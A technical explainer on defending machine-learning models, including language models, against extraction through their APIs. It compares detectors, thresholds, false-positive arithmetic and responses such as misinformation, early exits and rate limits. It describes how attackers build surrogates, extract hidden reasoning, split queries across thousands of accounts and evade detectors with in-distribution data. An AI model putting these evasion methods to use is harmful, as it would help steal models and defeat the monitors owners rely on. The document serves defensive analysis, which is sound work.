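# Model-extraction defenses that escalate only on suspicion

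## Copying a model through its answers, and the case for defending only on suspicion

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model using only its answers to their queries. The model's owner, such as a company that sells access to a chatbot or an image classifier, keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers' software send inputs and receive answers through an interface called an API. The attacker becomes a customer, collects many answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Researchers call the original the victim model and the copy the surrogate.

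The technique is older than chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated it against the prediction services of two companies, BigML and Amazon. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the total into a probability:

y = σ(w·x + b)

The squeezing function σ has an inverse, so anyone who sees the probability y can undo it:

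log(y / (1 − y)) = w·x + b

Every query therefore yields one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with n features has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen queries determine them exactly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, report that extraction usually takes one to four queries per parameter. Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, made the attacks weaker, but Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker could still do harm by training a new model on those classes.

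Nobody can solve for a modern language model's weights this way, because there are billions of them and no simple equations link them to the text it produces. Attackers instead train their own model on its answers.

### From queries to a surrogate

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction attacks on language models and broke them all into the same stages. The attacker first chooses queries. An attack called SeqKD takes them from a fixed pool, and the pool in this benchmark was 80% ordinary prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, topped up with questions from mathematics, science and common-sense datasets. QEDKS, a different attack, writes its own: starting from three seed questions, it produced 498 more from templates and another 499 by following up on the victim's answers. The attacker then sends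 the queries, stores the text that comes back, and trains the surrogate on the pairs. If B is the number of queries the attacker can afford, q a query and r the answer to it, the whole procedure is

D = {(q₁, r₁), …, (q_B, r_B)}, surrogate = Train(D)

The surrogate is rarely trained from scratch. In the benchmark's attack experiments, the victim was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and the surrogate began as an 8-billion-weight Llama model that could already hold a conversation. A surrogate can copy the victim's abilities with or without its wording, and an owner worried about a cheap competitor has reason to fear either kind. After 1,000 queries, the surrogates from SeqKD and from an attack called Model Leeching both averaged about 61% on six public tests, but they scored 0.337 and 0.073, respectively, on a measure of how closely their wording matched the victim's. Model Leeching keeps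 only the answer it parses out of each response, so its surrogate can solve the same problems without sounding like the victim.

Keeping the victim's weights secret does not prevent this kind of copying, because the surrogate learns from the victim's answers and the attacker never needs the weights. The surrogate may have a different size and design, and its weights need not resemble the victim's at all. The owner could protect the answers completely only by not selling them.

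Hiding part of a model's output gives limited protection against copying. Many language models write out their reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning trace is especially valuable for training a surrogate, so some companies hide it from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who obtained protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

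Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and most of it is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Distillation becomes extraction when the owner of the copied model has not agreed to it. The requests may look identical in either case, which is why it is hard for a defense to tell thieves from customers.

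### Detector, rule and response

Some protections work only after a model has been copied. An owner can plant a watermark in the model's outputs, or probe a suspect model for telltale behavior, and use the result to argue that the suspect is a copy. That may help in court, but it doesn't interfere with the copying itself. To do that, the owner has to change what the attacker receives or what the attacker must do to receive it, and such changes tend to burden honest customers too. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off in most earlier defenses between robustness and usefulness to legitimate users.

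An escalating defense tries to avoid that tradeoff by using the strong measure only on suspicious traffic. It has three parts, which are worth considering separately because a design can be good at one and poor at another.

The detector assigns a numerical score to a single query, an account's history, or a traffic window, which is a batch of queries judged together. A detector that scores each query separately cannot distinguish an ordinary request from one that is part of an extraction campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations are running a campaign.

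The rule turns the number into a decision. Zhao and colleagues write the general form as a threshold τ:

flag the traffic if score > τ, otherwise leave it alone

Owners usually set the threshold τ from honest traffic, because they have plenty of it. Liu and colleagues, for example, grouped honest queries into batches of 50, scored 16 batches, and for two of their three detectors placed the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. They then froze it and tested the detectors on fresh batches. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of extraction traffic that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of honest traffic that it flags.

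The response is whatever happens to flagged traffic, and there are several kinds:

- The owner can return false answers, so that the surrogate learns mistakes.
- Noisy answers are a milder version, in which the owner distorts probabilities or wording enough to spoil them as training material while trying to keep them usable.
- A puzzle makes the customer's computer do some work before it can read the answer; Dziedzic and colleagues report up to 100 times more computation for attackers and up to twice as much for regular users.
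- Limits cap how much an account may ask, and some defenses, as Chen and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, note, lengthen the wait as the number of queries rises.
- Refusal withholds the answer to a suspicious request.
- A ban closes the account, although Anthropic found that distillers replaced banned accounts with new ones.

A detector cannot stop model extraction unless something acts on its alerts. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, therefore classes query monitoring as a passive defense, which supplies signals and needs a preventive measure alongside it.

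### The arithmetic of escalation

Some responses are nearly free to compute, a wrong label for instance. Others are not. Trace Rewriting, one of the defenses in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, rewrites the complete answer before releasing it, so each protected request needs a further round of text generation. For measures like that, the saving from escalation is easy to write down. Let d be the cost of running the detector on one request, s the cost of the strong measure, and f the share of requests that the detector flags. Every request pays for the detector and only flagged requests pay for the strong measure, so the average extra cost per request is

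d + f·s

An always-on defense, which applies the strong measure to everything and needs no detector, costs s.

The flagged share f depends on how much extraction there is. Call the share of all traffic that really is extraction the base rate. Then

f = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, the detector costs 0.02 times as much as an ordinary answer, and the strong measure costs 2 times as much. The detector catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest ones. If 1% of traffic is extraction, the share of requests flagged is f = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.003, or about 1.2%. The average extra cost per request is then 0.02 + 0.012 × 2, or about 0.044 times the cost of an ordinary answer. The always-on defense would add 2, about 45 times as much.

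Escalation still saves most of the computation when the detector is fairly inaccurate. With a false positive rate of 5%, roughly the rate expected from a 95th-percentile threshold, the extra computation would be about 0.14 of an ordinary answer, compared with 2 if the defense ran on every request. A detector that uses a lot of computation reduces the saving more, because it runs on every request. If it used half as much as an ordinary answer, the total would be about 0.52 even with few false positives. Escalation stops saving computation only when d exceeds (1 − f)·s, which means the detector uses almost as much computation as the defense it triggers.

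On computing cost alone, then, the case for escalation is easy to make. Its weak point is the quality of the flags, and that depends heavily on the base rate. Here is the same invented detector on a million requests, once with 1% extraction and once with 0.01%:

| Per million requests | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Extraction requests flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
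| Honest requests | 990,000 | 999,900 |
| Honest requests flagged | 2,970 | about 3,000 |
| Share of all requests flagged (f) | about 1.2% | about 0.3% |
| Average extra cost per request | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 75% | about 3% |

In the right-hand column, the detector still catches 90% of dishonest requests and wrongly flags only 3 in 1,000 honest ones. But there are now 10,000 honest requests for every dishonest one, so false flags far outnumber correct ones, and 97% of flags fall on honest users. The cost per request has fallen, so an owner watching only the computing bill would see an improvement despite these false flags.

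To get back to three correct flags in four at the lower base rate, with the true positive rate unchanged, the owner would need a false positive rate of about 0.003%, a hundred times lower. For comparison, 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news account of Anthropic's defenses, gives the false positive rate of the company's classifiers as below 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, with the other invented figures kept, about 8% of flags would be correct. (Nobody outside the companies knows the real base rate, and it surely differs between services and between months.)

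Rates this low are also hard to establish. Liu and colleagues held out only four honest batches for measuring false positives, so the measured rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Two of their detectors flagged none of the four, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would do the same about one time in sixteen. Showing with ordinary statistical confidence that a rate is below 0.3% takes around a thousand independent honest samples with no false alarms.

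The harm done by a wrong flag depends on the response. A flag that is right 3% of the time may justify a short delay or a second, more careful check, but it is a poor reason to close a company's account. This is a reason to match the severity of the response to the confidence in the flag, with several steps between doing nothing and a ban.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula d + f·s measures only computation, so a detector that caught no extraction would lower the total by flagging fewer requests. In the example with a 1% base rate, cutting the true positive rate from 90% to zero would reduce the extra computation from 0.044 to 0.026. The owner's loss from a successful theft has to enter the decision separately, and for some models it outweighs any saving in computation.

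The example is also optimistic in treating the 90% true positive rate as a fixed property of the detector. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the rate depended almost entirely on the attack. A detector called MMD, which compares the distribution of incoming queries with that of honest ones, flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries and none of the 20 batches of SeqKD queries, so an owner who had tested it only against QEDKS would have estimated its true positive rate at 100%. MMD probably missed SeqKD because that attack mostly sent prompts that real users had written, whereas a thousand QEDKS queries grown from three seeds cluster in a way that honest traffic does not. An older detector, PRADA, caught 5% of SeqKD batches and no QEDKS batches, and flagged one of the four honest batches.

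According to *MISLEADER* (Cheng, 2025), most existing defenses have a related weakness: they assume that attackers send out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the victim model was trained to handle. Attackers don't have to send such inputs, and they can also limit how many queries they make. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) describes an attack that needs few queries and argues that monitoring would struggle to distinguish it from regular use. The same paper raises account splitting, in which one attacker divides queries among many accounts so that each looks normal. Attackers have already done this. Anthropic attributes the campaigns it reported in February 2026 to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

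An attacker may already have collected useful answers by the time a detector catches the extraction. A detector that judges windows of 50 queries needs 50 queries before it can decide, and the attacker keeps the answers unless the owner withholds them in the meantime. Fifty answers to one account matter little, but if each of 24,000 accounts collected a single window of answers before its first flag, the total would be 1.2 million. Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack, according to 许, which is fast for a ban but leaves time for many automated queries. Later responses can limit how many more answers the attacker gets, but they can't take back the ones already given. The true positive rate does not measure this delay. If it is calculated per account, a detector that flags an account on its last day may score the same as one that flags it on its first.

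The formula assigns the same value, s, to each honest customer who crosses the threshold as to someone copying the model. Because s measures only computation, the formula leaves out the harm to a customer who relies on a spoiled answer, or whose product stops working because its supplier has cut it off. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges blocking a small share of legitimate requests and charging for them, under a policy that applies only where the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

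Such errors are also unlikely to fall evenly. Three thousand false flags could be the daily traffic of a few firms whose legitimate work resembles extraction, rather than one flag each for three thousand people. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article on a German news site, describes what may be a case of this. On November 24, 2026, an anonymous poster on the programmers' forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models, and guessed that the trigger was a set of automated benchmarks that ran whenever staff changed their AI settings. KIberblick stresses that nothing beyond the post supports the story, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. The suspected trigger is still plausible, because an automated benchmark sends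 many similar, carefully structured questions and stores every answer, as someone building a training set would.

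## Adaptive Misinformation and Dynamic Neural Fortresses: acting on a single unfamiliar input

The simplest detectors score each input separately and keep no record of who sent it. For an image classifier, the usual warning sign is an out-of-distribution picture, meaning one unlike the pictures it was trained on. An attacker who wants to copy a dog-breed classifier may not have many photographs of dogs, so they send photographs of cats. The answers still help them because the victim returns a probability for every breed, and a surrogate trained to reproduce those probabilities on cats also learns much of how the victim classifies dogs.

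Adaptive Misinformation responds to unfamiliar pictures with a second model that the owner has trained to give wrong answers, which takes extra computation. Dynamic Neural Fortresses reduces computation by answering them from an early part of the network and skipping the rest.

### Adaptive Misinformation

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes a defense built around two attacks. In KnockoffNets, the attacker queries the victim with real pictures from another public dataset. In Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), the attacker starts with a few genuine examples and makes new ones by slightly changing each picture in the direction that most raises the current surrogate's error. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that the victim's top probability was usually high on ordinary test pictures and much lower on the pictures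 from both attacks.

Their detector is simply this top probability, which researchers often call the model's confidence. If the victim's probabilities for K classes are y₁ to y_K, then

y_max = max(y₁, …, y_K); flag the input if y_max ≤ τ

The victim computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. But neural networks sometimes give high probabilities to pictures unlike anything in their training data. To reduce this problem, Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the victim on unrelated pictures and penalized it for giving them unequal probabilities across the classes. This technique, called outlier exposure, widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

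The second model learns from the same pictures and correct labels as the victim, but with a loss that rewards mistakes. If p is the probability it gives to the correct class, then Kariyappa and Qureshi set its loss on that picture to

loss = −log(1 − p)

The loss is 2.3 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9 and falls to 0.01 when that probability is 0.01, so training drives the probability toward zero.

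The customer receives a weighted average of the two models' outputs:

answer = (1 − α) × victim's probabilities + α × second model's probabilities

α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 as the victim's confidence falls past the threshold, and ν controls how abruptly it rises. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and truck, and its owner has set τ at 0.70. An attacker sends a picture of a wolf. The victim's probabilities are 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for truck, and the second model's are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The victim's confidence is 0.10 below the threshold, so the exponent is −100 and α is 1 to forty-three decimal places. The attacker therefore receives the second model's answer and records the wolf as a truck.

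If the victim had given dog a probability of 0.95, α would have been practically 0 and the attacker would have received the genuine answer. Because ν is so high, the outputs mix only in a narrow band around the threshold. At a confidence of 0.701, α is about 0.27, and genuine probabilities of 0.701, 0.199 and 0.100 become 0.526, 0.159 and 0.315. At 0.705, α is already below 0.01.

Raising τ catches more attack queries and more honest ones. (Kariyappa and Qureshi's text has this the other way round, but their formula is clear.)

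Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defense on four image classifiers, one each for handwritten digits, clothing, flowers, and the small pictures of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The KnockoffNets attacker had 50,000 queries. The JBDA attacker started with 150 genuine examples and doubled the set six times, to 9,600. They report that the defense cut surrogate accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

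Adaptive Misinformation had its most striking result on the flower classifier, where the KnockoffNets surrogate reached only 14.3% accuracy. The surrogate reached 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, an always-on defense, when it was adjusted to leave honest users with the same accuracy. But honest users got only about 91% accuracy under either defense, compared with 98.2% before any misinformation. That loss of about seven percentage points is far larger than the headline figure of half a point. An owner who cannot accept it has to lower the threshold, which lets the attacker train a better surrogate.

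Prediction Poisoning mixes every answer with a distribution chosen to push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction. Finding that distribution takes several gradient computations per query, which Kariyappa and Qureshi estimate is several orders of magnitude more computation than an ordinary prediction. The method also degrades answers to honest users as much as answers to suspicious ones. When they increased the perturbation, accuracy for honest users fell to zero, while surrogates of the digit and flower classifiers still reached close to 50% because the altered probabilities remained correlated with the original ones.

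Adaptive Misinformation less than doubles the computation, since it adds only a second prediction. An owner could avoid most of this extra computation by running the second model only when the victim's confidence is near or below the threshold. In the formula d + f·s, the detector's computation d is close to zero, and the strong measure's computation s is about that of one more prediction. Adaptive Misinformation's advantage over Prediction Poisoning was smaller against JBDA. When the JBDA attacker trained on only the top class of each answer, the two defenses did about equally well, with Adaptive Misinformation sometimes slightly ahead.

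An attacker who knows of the defense can discard every answer with a low top probability. Genuine answers always have a high one, so this filter keeps them and removes some of the false ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the owner can adjust the second model until its confidence looks the same as the victim's, and that so few of the attacker's queries receive genuine answers that the attacker would need a much larger budget anyway. Both replies are reasonable, but the paper supports them with argument rather than measurements. Kariyappa and Qureshi also concede that the defense does not suit customers who use the probabilities in further calculations, because it distorts the probabilities.

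### Dynamic Neural Fortresses

In *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier defenses use as much computation on attackers as on customers. They also want to protect the network's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, which can be expensive to find.

Their defense relies on an early-exit network. A deep network passes a picture through many layers, and normally only the last one produces a classification. An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached partway along. If the largest class probability at an exit reaches that exit's threshold, the system returns the answer and skips the remaining layers. For CIFAR-10, Luan and colleagues added four early exits to a ResNet34 network, with thresholds of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. They trained only the new classifiers, which added less than 0.5% to the number of parameters.

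Early exits alone would treat customers and attackers alike, so Luan and colleagues trained the exits on two sets of pictures: the victim's own training data, and unfamiliar pictures from an image generator. One part of the training controls the entropy of each exit's probabilities,

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

With ten classes, H is 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal and 0 when one class has a probability of 1. For familiar pictures, training raises H at the early exits and lowers it at the last one, which makes the pictures less likely to leave early. For unfamiliar pictures, training does the reverse, so the predictions at the early exits become confident and the pictures leave there.

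The rest of the training determines what the answer is worth. Let X be the picture, Y its label and Z the features that the network has computed by a given exit. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For familiar pictures, training minimizes

I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

which discards irrelevant detail and keeps what predicts the label. For unfamiliar pictures, Luan and colleagues reverse both signs, which weakens the link between features and label. An unfamiliar picture should therefore leave early with a confident answer that teaches a surrogate very little.

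Dynamic Neural Fortresses lets an image exit the network early when confidence is high near the start, and it has no separate detector to flag suspicious inputs. Adaptive Misinformation instead treats an input as suspicious when confidence is low at the end of the network.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The attacker used a generator to make 20 million synthetic pictures, received full probabilities for them and trained a smaller network, ResNet-18. GRAD is another always-on defense that tries to misdirect the surrogate's training. MeCo, also always-on, retrains the victim and adds a random disturbance to each input.

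| Defense | Surrogate accuracy | Honest accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 94.9% | 10.1 s |
| Prediction Poisoning | 78.1% | 94.6% | 382.5 s |
| GRAD | 79.3% | 94.7% | 183.5 s |
| MeCo | 51.7% | 94.2% | 10.4 s |
| Dynamic Neural Fortresses | 53.9% | 94.3% | 6.4 s honest, 5.4 s attack |

Prediction Poisoning took 38 times as long as no defense, and 176 times as long on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The case for acting only on suspicion is very strong against defenses that slow. It is weaker against MeCo, which protects every answer, adds about 2% to the running time, and did slightly better than Dynamic Neural Fortresses in this test.

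MeCo did much worse in another experiment, in which Luan and colleagues ran a KnockoffNets attack on a classifier of 200 bird species, using pictures of everyday objects as queries. The surrogate reached 55.5% accuracy with no defense, 51.3% against MeCo and 15.3% against Dynamic Neural Fortresses. Accuracy for honest users fell from 81.2% to 80.1%.

The defense is weaker when the victim returns only its top class. In a CIFAR-10 attack designed for that setting, the defense lowered the surrogate's accuracy only from 84.7% to 76.5%. Most of the protection comes from the training on unfamiliar pictures. When Luan and colleagues removed that training and left only the early exits, the surrogate in the full-probability attack reached 78.9% accuracy.

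The saving in computation is real, but most of it has little to do with suspicion. Luan and colleagues recorded where pictures left the network:

| Exit | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pictures | 5.4% | 33.8% | 52.9% | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| Attack pictures | 54.9% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 26.3% | 8.8% |

The design is meant to keep honest users' pictures in the network until late exits, but 92% of them left by the third exit, while 35% of attackers' pictures went past it. Honest queries took 37% less time than in the undefended network, and attack queries took 47% less. If extraction queries made up 1% of traffic, honest queries would account for about 99% of the total time saved. An owner could get much of this saving from an ordinary early-exit network not built for defense.

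By the same figures, the first exit would be a poor detector. Treating every picture that left there as suspicious would catch 55% of attackers' pictures and wrongly flag 5.4% of honest ones. If 1% of all pictures came from attackers, only about 9% of the flagged pictures would be theirs. Mistaking an honest picture for an attacker's does little harm in this design. An honest picture that leaves early usually does so because it is easy to classify, and honest accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about half a point.

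The evidence that the defense hides the architecture is weaker. Luan and colleagues tested it against a known attack that estimates the width of a network's last hidden layer. The class scores are a linear function of that layer's values, so an attacker can estimate the width by collecting the scores for many inputs and counting the independent directions among them. The defended network answers from several exits, whose layers were 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 values wide in this test. The attack returned 137, which matches none of these widths but is close to 140. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the defense does not protect the whole architecture.

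Early exits also give attackers a new target, the set of exit thresholds. *A Model Stealing Attack Against Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2023) had already identified this target and noted that earlier attacks failed to capture it. Answers from early exits should also arrive sooner, so an attacker who times them may learn something about the exits.

Luan and colleagues tested attackers who knew of the defense. One added the same entropy term to the surrogate's training, and another did this and also gave the surrogate the same early-exit design. Their surrogates reached 57.6% and 59.1%, a little above the original 53.9%. But these attackers changed only how they trained the surrogate, and an attacker who changed the pictures would be more worrying.

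### RADEP

*RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) combines several defenses. It first trains the victim model on deliberately altered inputs. When a query arrives, it computes a suspicion score from four measures of uncertainty: the top probability, the entropy, the gap between the two likeliest classes, and an estimate of how uncertain the model's probabilities are. It also checks for unusual query rates and patterns, but the score alone determines whether the noise added to the answer is low, medium or high. The owner also plants watermarks and trigger inputs to recognize stolen copies later.

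RADEP detected attacks better than the out-of-distribution detector from Adaptive Misinformation. Across three attacks and four datasets, Chakraborty and colleagues measured detection accuracies of 73% to 96% for RADEP and 66% to 86% for the older detector. They do not give false positive rates, which an owner would need to estimate the harm to customers. On CIFAR-10, RADEP reduced the KnockoffNets surrogate's accuracy from 69.4% to 47.1% when the victim returned only its top class, but only from 73.0% to 68.6% when the victim returned full probabilities.

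RADEP takes less than 0.01 milliseconds to detect a suspicious query, but altering an answer takes 15 milliseconds for digits and 60 for the largest pictures, at least 1,500 times as long. These timings would favor escalation if unsuspicious queries skipped the response step, but even the least suspicious queries receive the low level of noise, so most of the response time is spent on every query. The detection time also looks too short to include the fourth uncertainty measure, for which Chakraborty and colleagues suggest running the model several times on the same input. They report no timing for the undefended model, so the relative overhead is unknown, and they don't report how accurate the defended model is for honest users.

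### When the attacker's pictures look ordinary

All three designs depend to some degree on attackers sending inputs that honest customers would not send. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested how well a detector can tell attackers' inputs from honest ones. They trained a dedicated detector to distinguish the victim's training pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then used other ImageNet pictures as the attacker's queries. They also tried the plain confidence score, with the threshold set to pass 95% of honest queries.

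| What the victim classifies | Dedicated detector: attack queries caught | Dedicated detector: honest queries passed | Plain confidence: attack queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 77% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 96% | 96% | 33% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 39% |
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 63% | 56% | 13% |

The plain confidence score did badly in almost every case. Kariyappa and Qureshi's version should do better, because outlier exposure trains the victim model to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The dedicated detector worked well for specialized classifiers, and the results barely changed when Atli and colleagues drew the attacker's queries from a different public collection.

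It failed on everyday objects because 42% of that classifier's 256 classes also appear in ImageNet, so the attacker's pictures were much like a customer's and hard to detect. This is a problem for owners of general-purpose models, which accept nearly any kind of input.

An attacker can produce the same failure against a specialized model by collecting suitable pictures. Atli and colleagues argue that public datasets, search engines and data vendors make it unrealistic to assume that an attacker lacks them. The pictures don't need labels, because the victim model supplies those. If the attacker's pictures come from the same distribution as honest users' pictures, any rule based only on the picture must flag both at the same rate. The share of flags that are correct then equals the share of queries that are extraction, whatever the threshold. If 1% of queries were extraction, 1% of flags would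 be correct, the same as flagging queries at random.

Zhao and colleagues call extraction with data from the victim's own domain the most straightforward approach, and attacks without any real data the most challenging. A defense that catches only unfamiliar inputs therefore works best against the attackers whose task is already hardest.

Luan and colleagues do report a test with in-distribution data, but it used JBDA, an attack that starts from genuine examples and distorts them. On CIFAR-10, with a different victim network, Dynamic Neural Fortresses reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 56.6% to 40.6%. Prediction Poisoning did nearly as well, at 42.5%. This result shows that Dynamic Neural Fortresses gives some protection against altered copies of familiar pictures, but not how well it works when an attacker sends thousands of new, natural in-distribution pictures.

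As Atli and colleagues point out, an attacker cannot evade a single-input detector by splitting the attack among many accounts, because a picture gets the same score whoever sends it. Detectors that rely on an account's history lack this protection. *ADS-C* (2026) lists both in-distribution data and multiple accounts as problems for detection-based defenses in general, but an owner choosing a particular detector may face only one of them.

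These defenses can also make the opposite error and treat an honest user with unusual data as an attacker. Suppose a clinic sends retina scans from a new type of camera to a classifier that was not trained on such scans. An undefended model might give its best guess a probability of 0.55, low enough that the clinic would know to check it. Adaptive Misinformation would replace that guess with an answer from a second model, trained to avoid the correct class. If the owner had also adjusted the second model's confidence to hide the switch from attackers, the clinic would not see that low probability either. Dynamic Neural Fortresses might give the clinic a confident answer from its first exit, because its training encourages early, confident answers to unfamiliar pictures.

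The published accuracy figures do not capture this harm. Kariyappa and Qureshi, like Luan and colleagues, measured accuracy for honest users on held-out pictures from the victim's own dataset, so their honest users never send anything unusual. Real customers would include people with old cameras, rare diseases and badly lit photographs. Adaptive Misinformation looks especially hard to justify where a wrong answer could injure someone. Atli and colleagues raise a similar objection to deliberately false predictions in malware detection.

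*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects models that work on networks of linked data, still assumes that attack queries are likely to be out-of-distribution. *DiMEx* (2026) proposes a better test for synthetic pictures. The owner trains several small models on different parts of the data and counts how many agree with the main model on the top class. Synthetic pictures tend to produce disagreement because the attacker has tuned them against the main model alone. The test may catch pictures from a sophisticated generator, but an attacker's natural pictures from the right domain should produce as much agreement as a customer's.

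### Defending every answer

Cheng responds by dropping the trigger. *MISLEADER* argues that modern models learn from large amounts of varied, public data, and that attackers can obtain similarly broad data suited to the task. If the owner cannot tell attackers from customers, everyone has to get answers from the same protected model, and those answers must be accurate but hard to learn from.

Cheng trains such a model by simulating the theft. The simulated attacker's queries are altered versions of the victim's training pictures, cropped, flipped, distorted or recolored. In each round, a practice surrogate first learns to match the protected model on these altered pictures. The protected model then changes to reduce

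(its disagreement with the original model on clean pictures) − λ × (the surrogate's disagreement with it on altered pictures)

The first term keeps honest answers accurate, and the second rewards the protected model for being hard to imitate. The number λ sets the balance between them, and Cheng kept it between 0.001 and 0.1, so accuracy counts for far more. Cheng trained three protected models with different architectures and returned the average of their probabilities. The variety matters because surrogates did best when they shared the protected model's architecture, and no single architecture matches all three.

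In the CIFAR-10 attack with synthetic images and full probabilities, the surrogate reached 40.7% accuracy against MISLEADER and 53.9% against Dynamic Neural Fortresses. (Cheng's figures for Dynamic Neural Fortresses match the original paper's to two decimal places, so they may not come from a fresh run.) On handwritten digits, the surrogate reached 11.8% against MISLEADER, close to guessing among ten classes, and 56.0% against Dynamic Neural Fortresses. But when the victim returned only its top class on CIFAR-100, one surrogate reached 55.8% against MISLEADER and 53.0% against Dynamic Neural Fortresses.

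Honest users' answers did not become less accurate in these tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because averaging several models tends to cancel out their individual mistakes. One of the main reasons to wait for suspicion is to avoid harming honest users' answers, and that reason does not apply here.

Cheng reports no running times, so the amount of computation the defense needs is less clear. Three models answer every query, with no detector to limit the extra work to suspicious customers. The three networks differ in size from the original, so the computation need not triple. Dynamic Neural Fortresses, by contrast, reduced the running time. Cheng's defense also takes more computation to train, because the owner has to train a practice surrogate alongside each protected model. Cheng names more efficient training as a goal for future work.

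It is also unclear how far MISLEADER solves the problem that motivated it. Cheng tested KnockoffNets with queries described as similar to the victim's training data, and the CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 54.9%. That is encouraging, but similar data is easier to defend against than data from the same source. An attacker who sent new pictures of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10 would receive the correct top class about 95% of the time, as a customer would. The attacker could ignore the other probabilities and train on those labels.

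Cheng's own theory has the same gap. For attackers who generate their pictures, Cheng proves that the surrogate's average error on honest inputs can differ from its error on the attacker's inputs by at most

2ρL × W

Here W measures how far apart the two kinds of input are, while ρ and L limit how sharply the loss and the models can change between nearby inputs. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a surrogate may be poor when W is large, but it doesn't have to be. If the attacker's pictures match a customer's, W is zero, and a surrogate that imitates the victim well on the attacker's pictures will do equally well on the customer's.

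## VarDetect, B4B and QUEEN: acting on an account's history

A customer and someone stealing a model may send some of the same pictures, but their full query histories are likely to differ. A garden center's app sends a classifier pictures of plants, whereas someone copying the whole model needs answers from every part of it. Detectors that keep a history for each account try to exploit this difference. Some compare an account's recent queries with the victim model's training data. Others measure how much of the model's range the account has explored, which can work even when each picture looks like one a customer would send.

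### VarDetect's window of 100 queries

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, built VarDetect, a monitor for image classifiers. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers (here 32) from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. They trained it on the victim's own training pictures and on copies blended with random noise, so the owner needs no examples of real attacks. The training pushed the two sets into different regions of the 32-dimensional space.

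VarDetect stores the last 100 queries from each account. Once it has 100, each new query replaces the oldest, and VarDetect measures how far the compressed queries lie from the compressed training pictures. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(A, B) = ‖average of φ(a) over A − average of φ(b) over B‖

The function φ turns each point into a long list of features, so the averages differ when the two sets differ in position, spread or shape. An account whose queries resemble the training pictures scores close to zero.

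VarDetect raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Pal and colleagues suggest that the owner set several thresholds, with a more severe alarm for each higher one, and let a security team investigate before acting. If the alarm is false, the team can add the customer's pictures to the autoencoder's training data.

They also ran VarDetect as an automatic defense that blocked any account crossing a single threshold. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy without and with the defense, for attackers who could send up to 100,000 queries.

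| Victim classifies | Random noise as queries | Altered genuine pictures | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 25.3% → 7.6% | 84.7% → 75.5% | 80.8% → 12.2% |
| Traffic signs | 69.1% → 5.2% | 90.4% → 54.1% | 84.5% → 6.7% |
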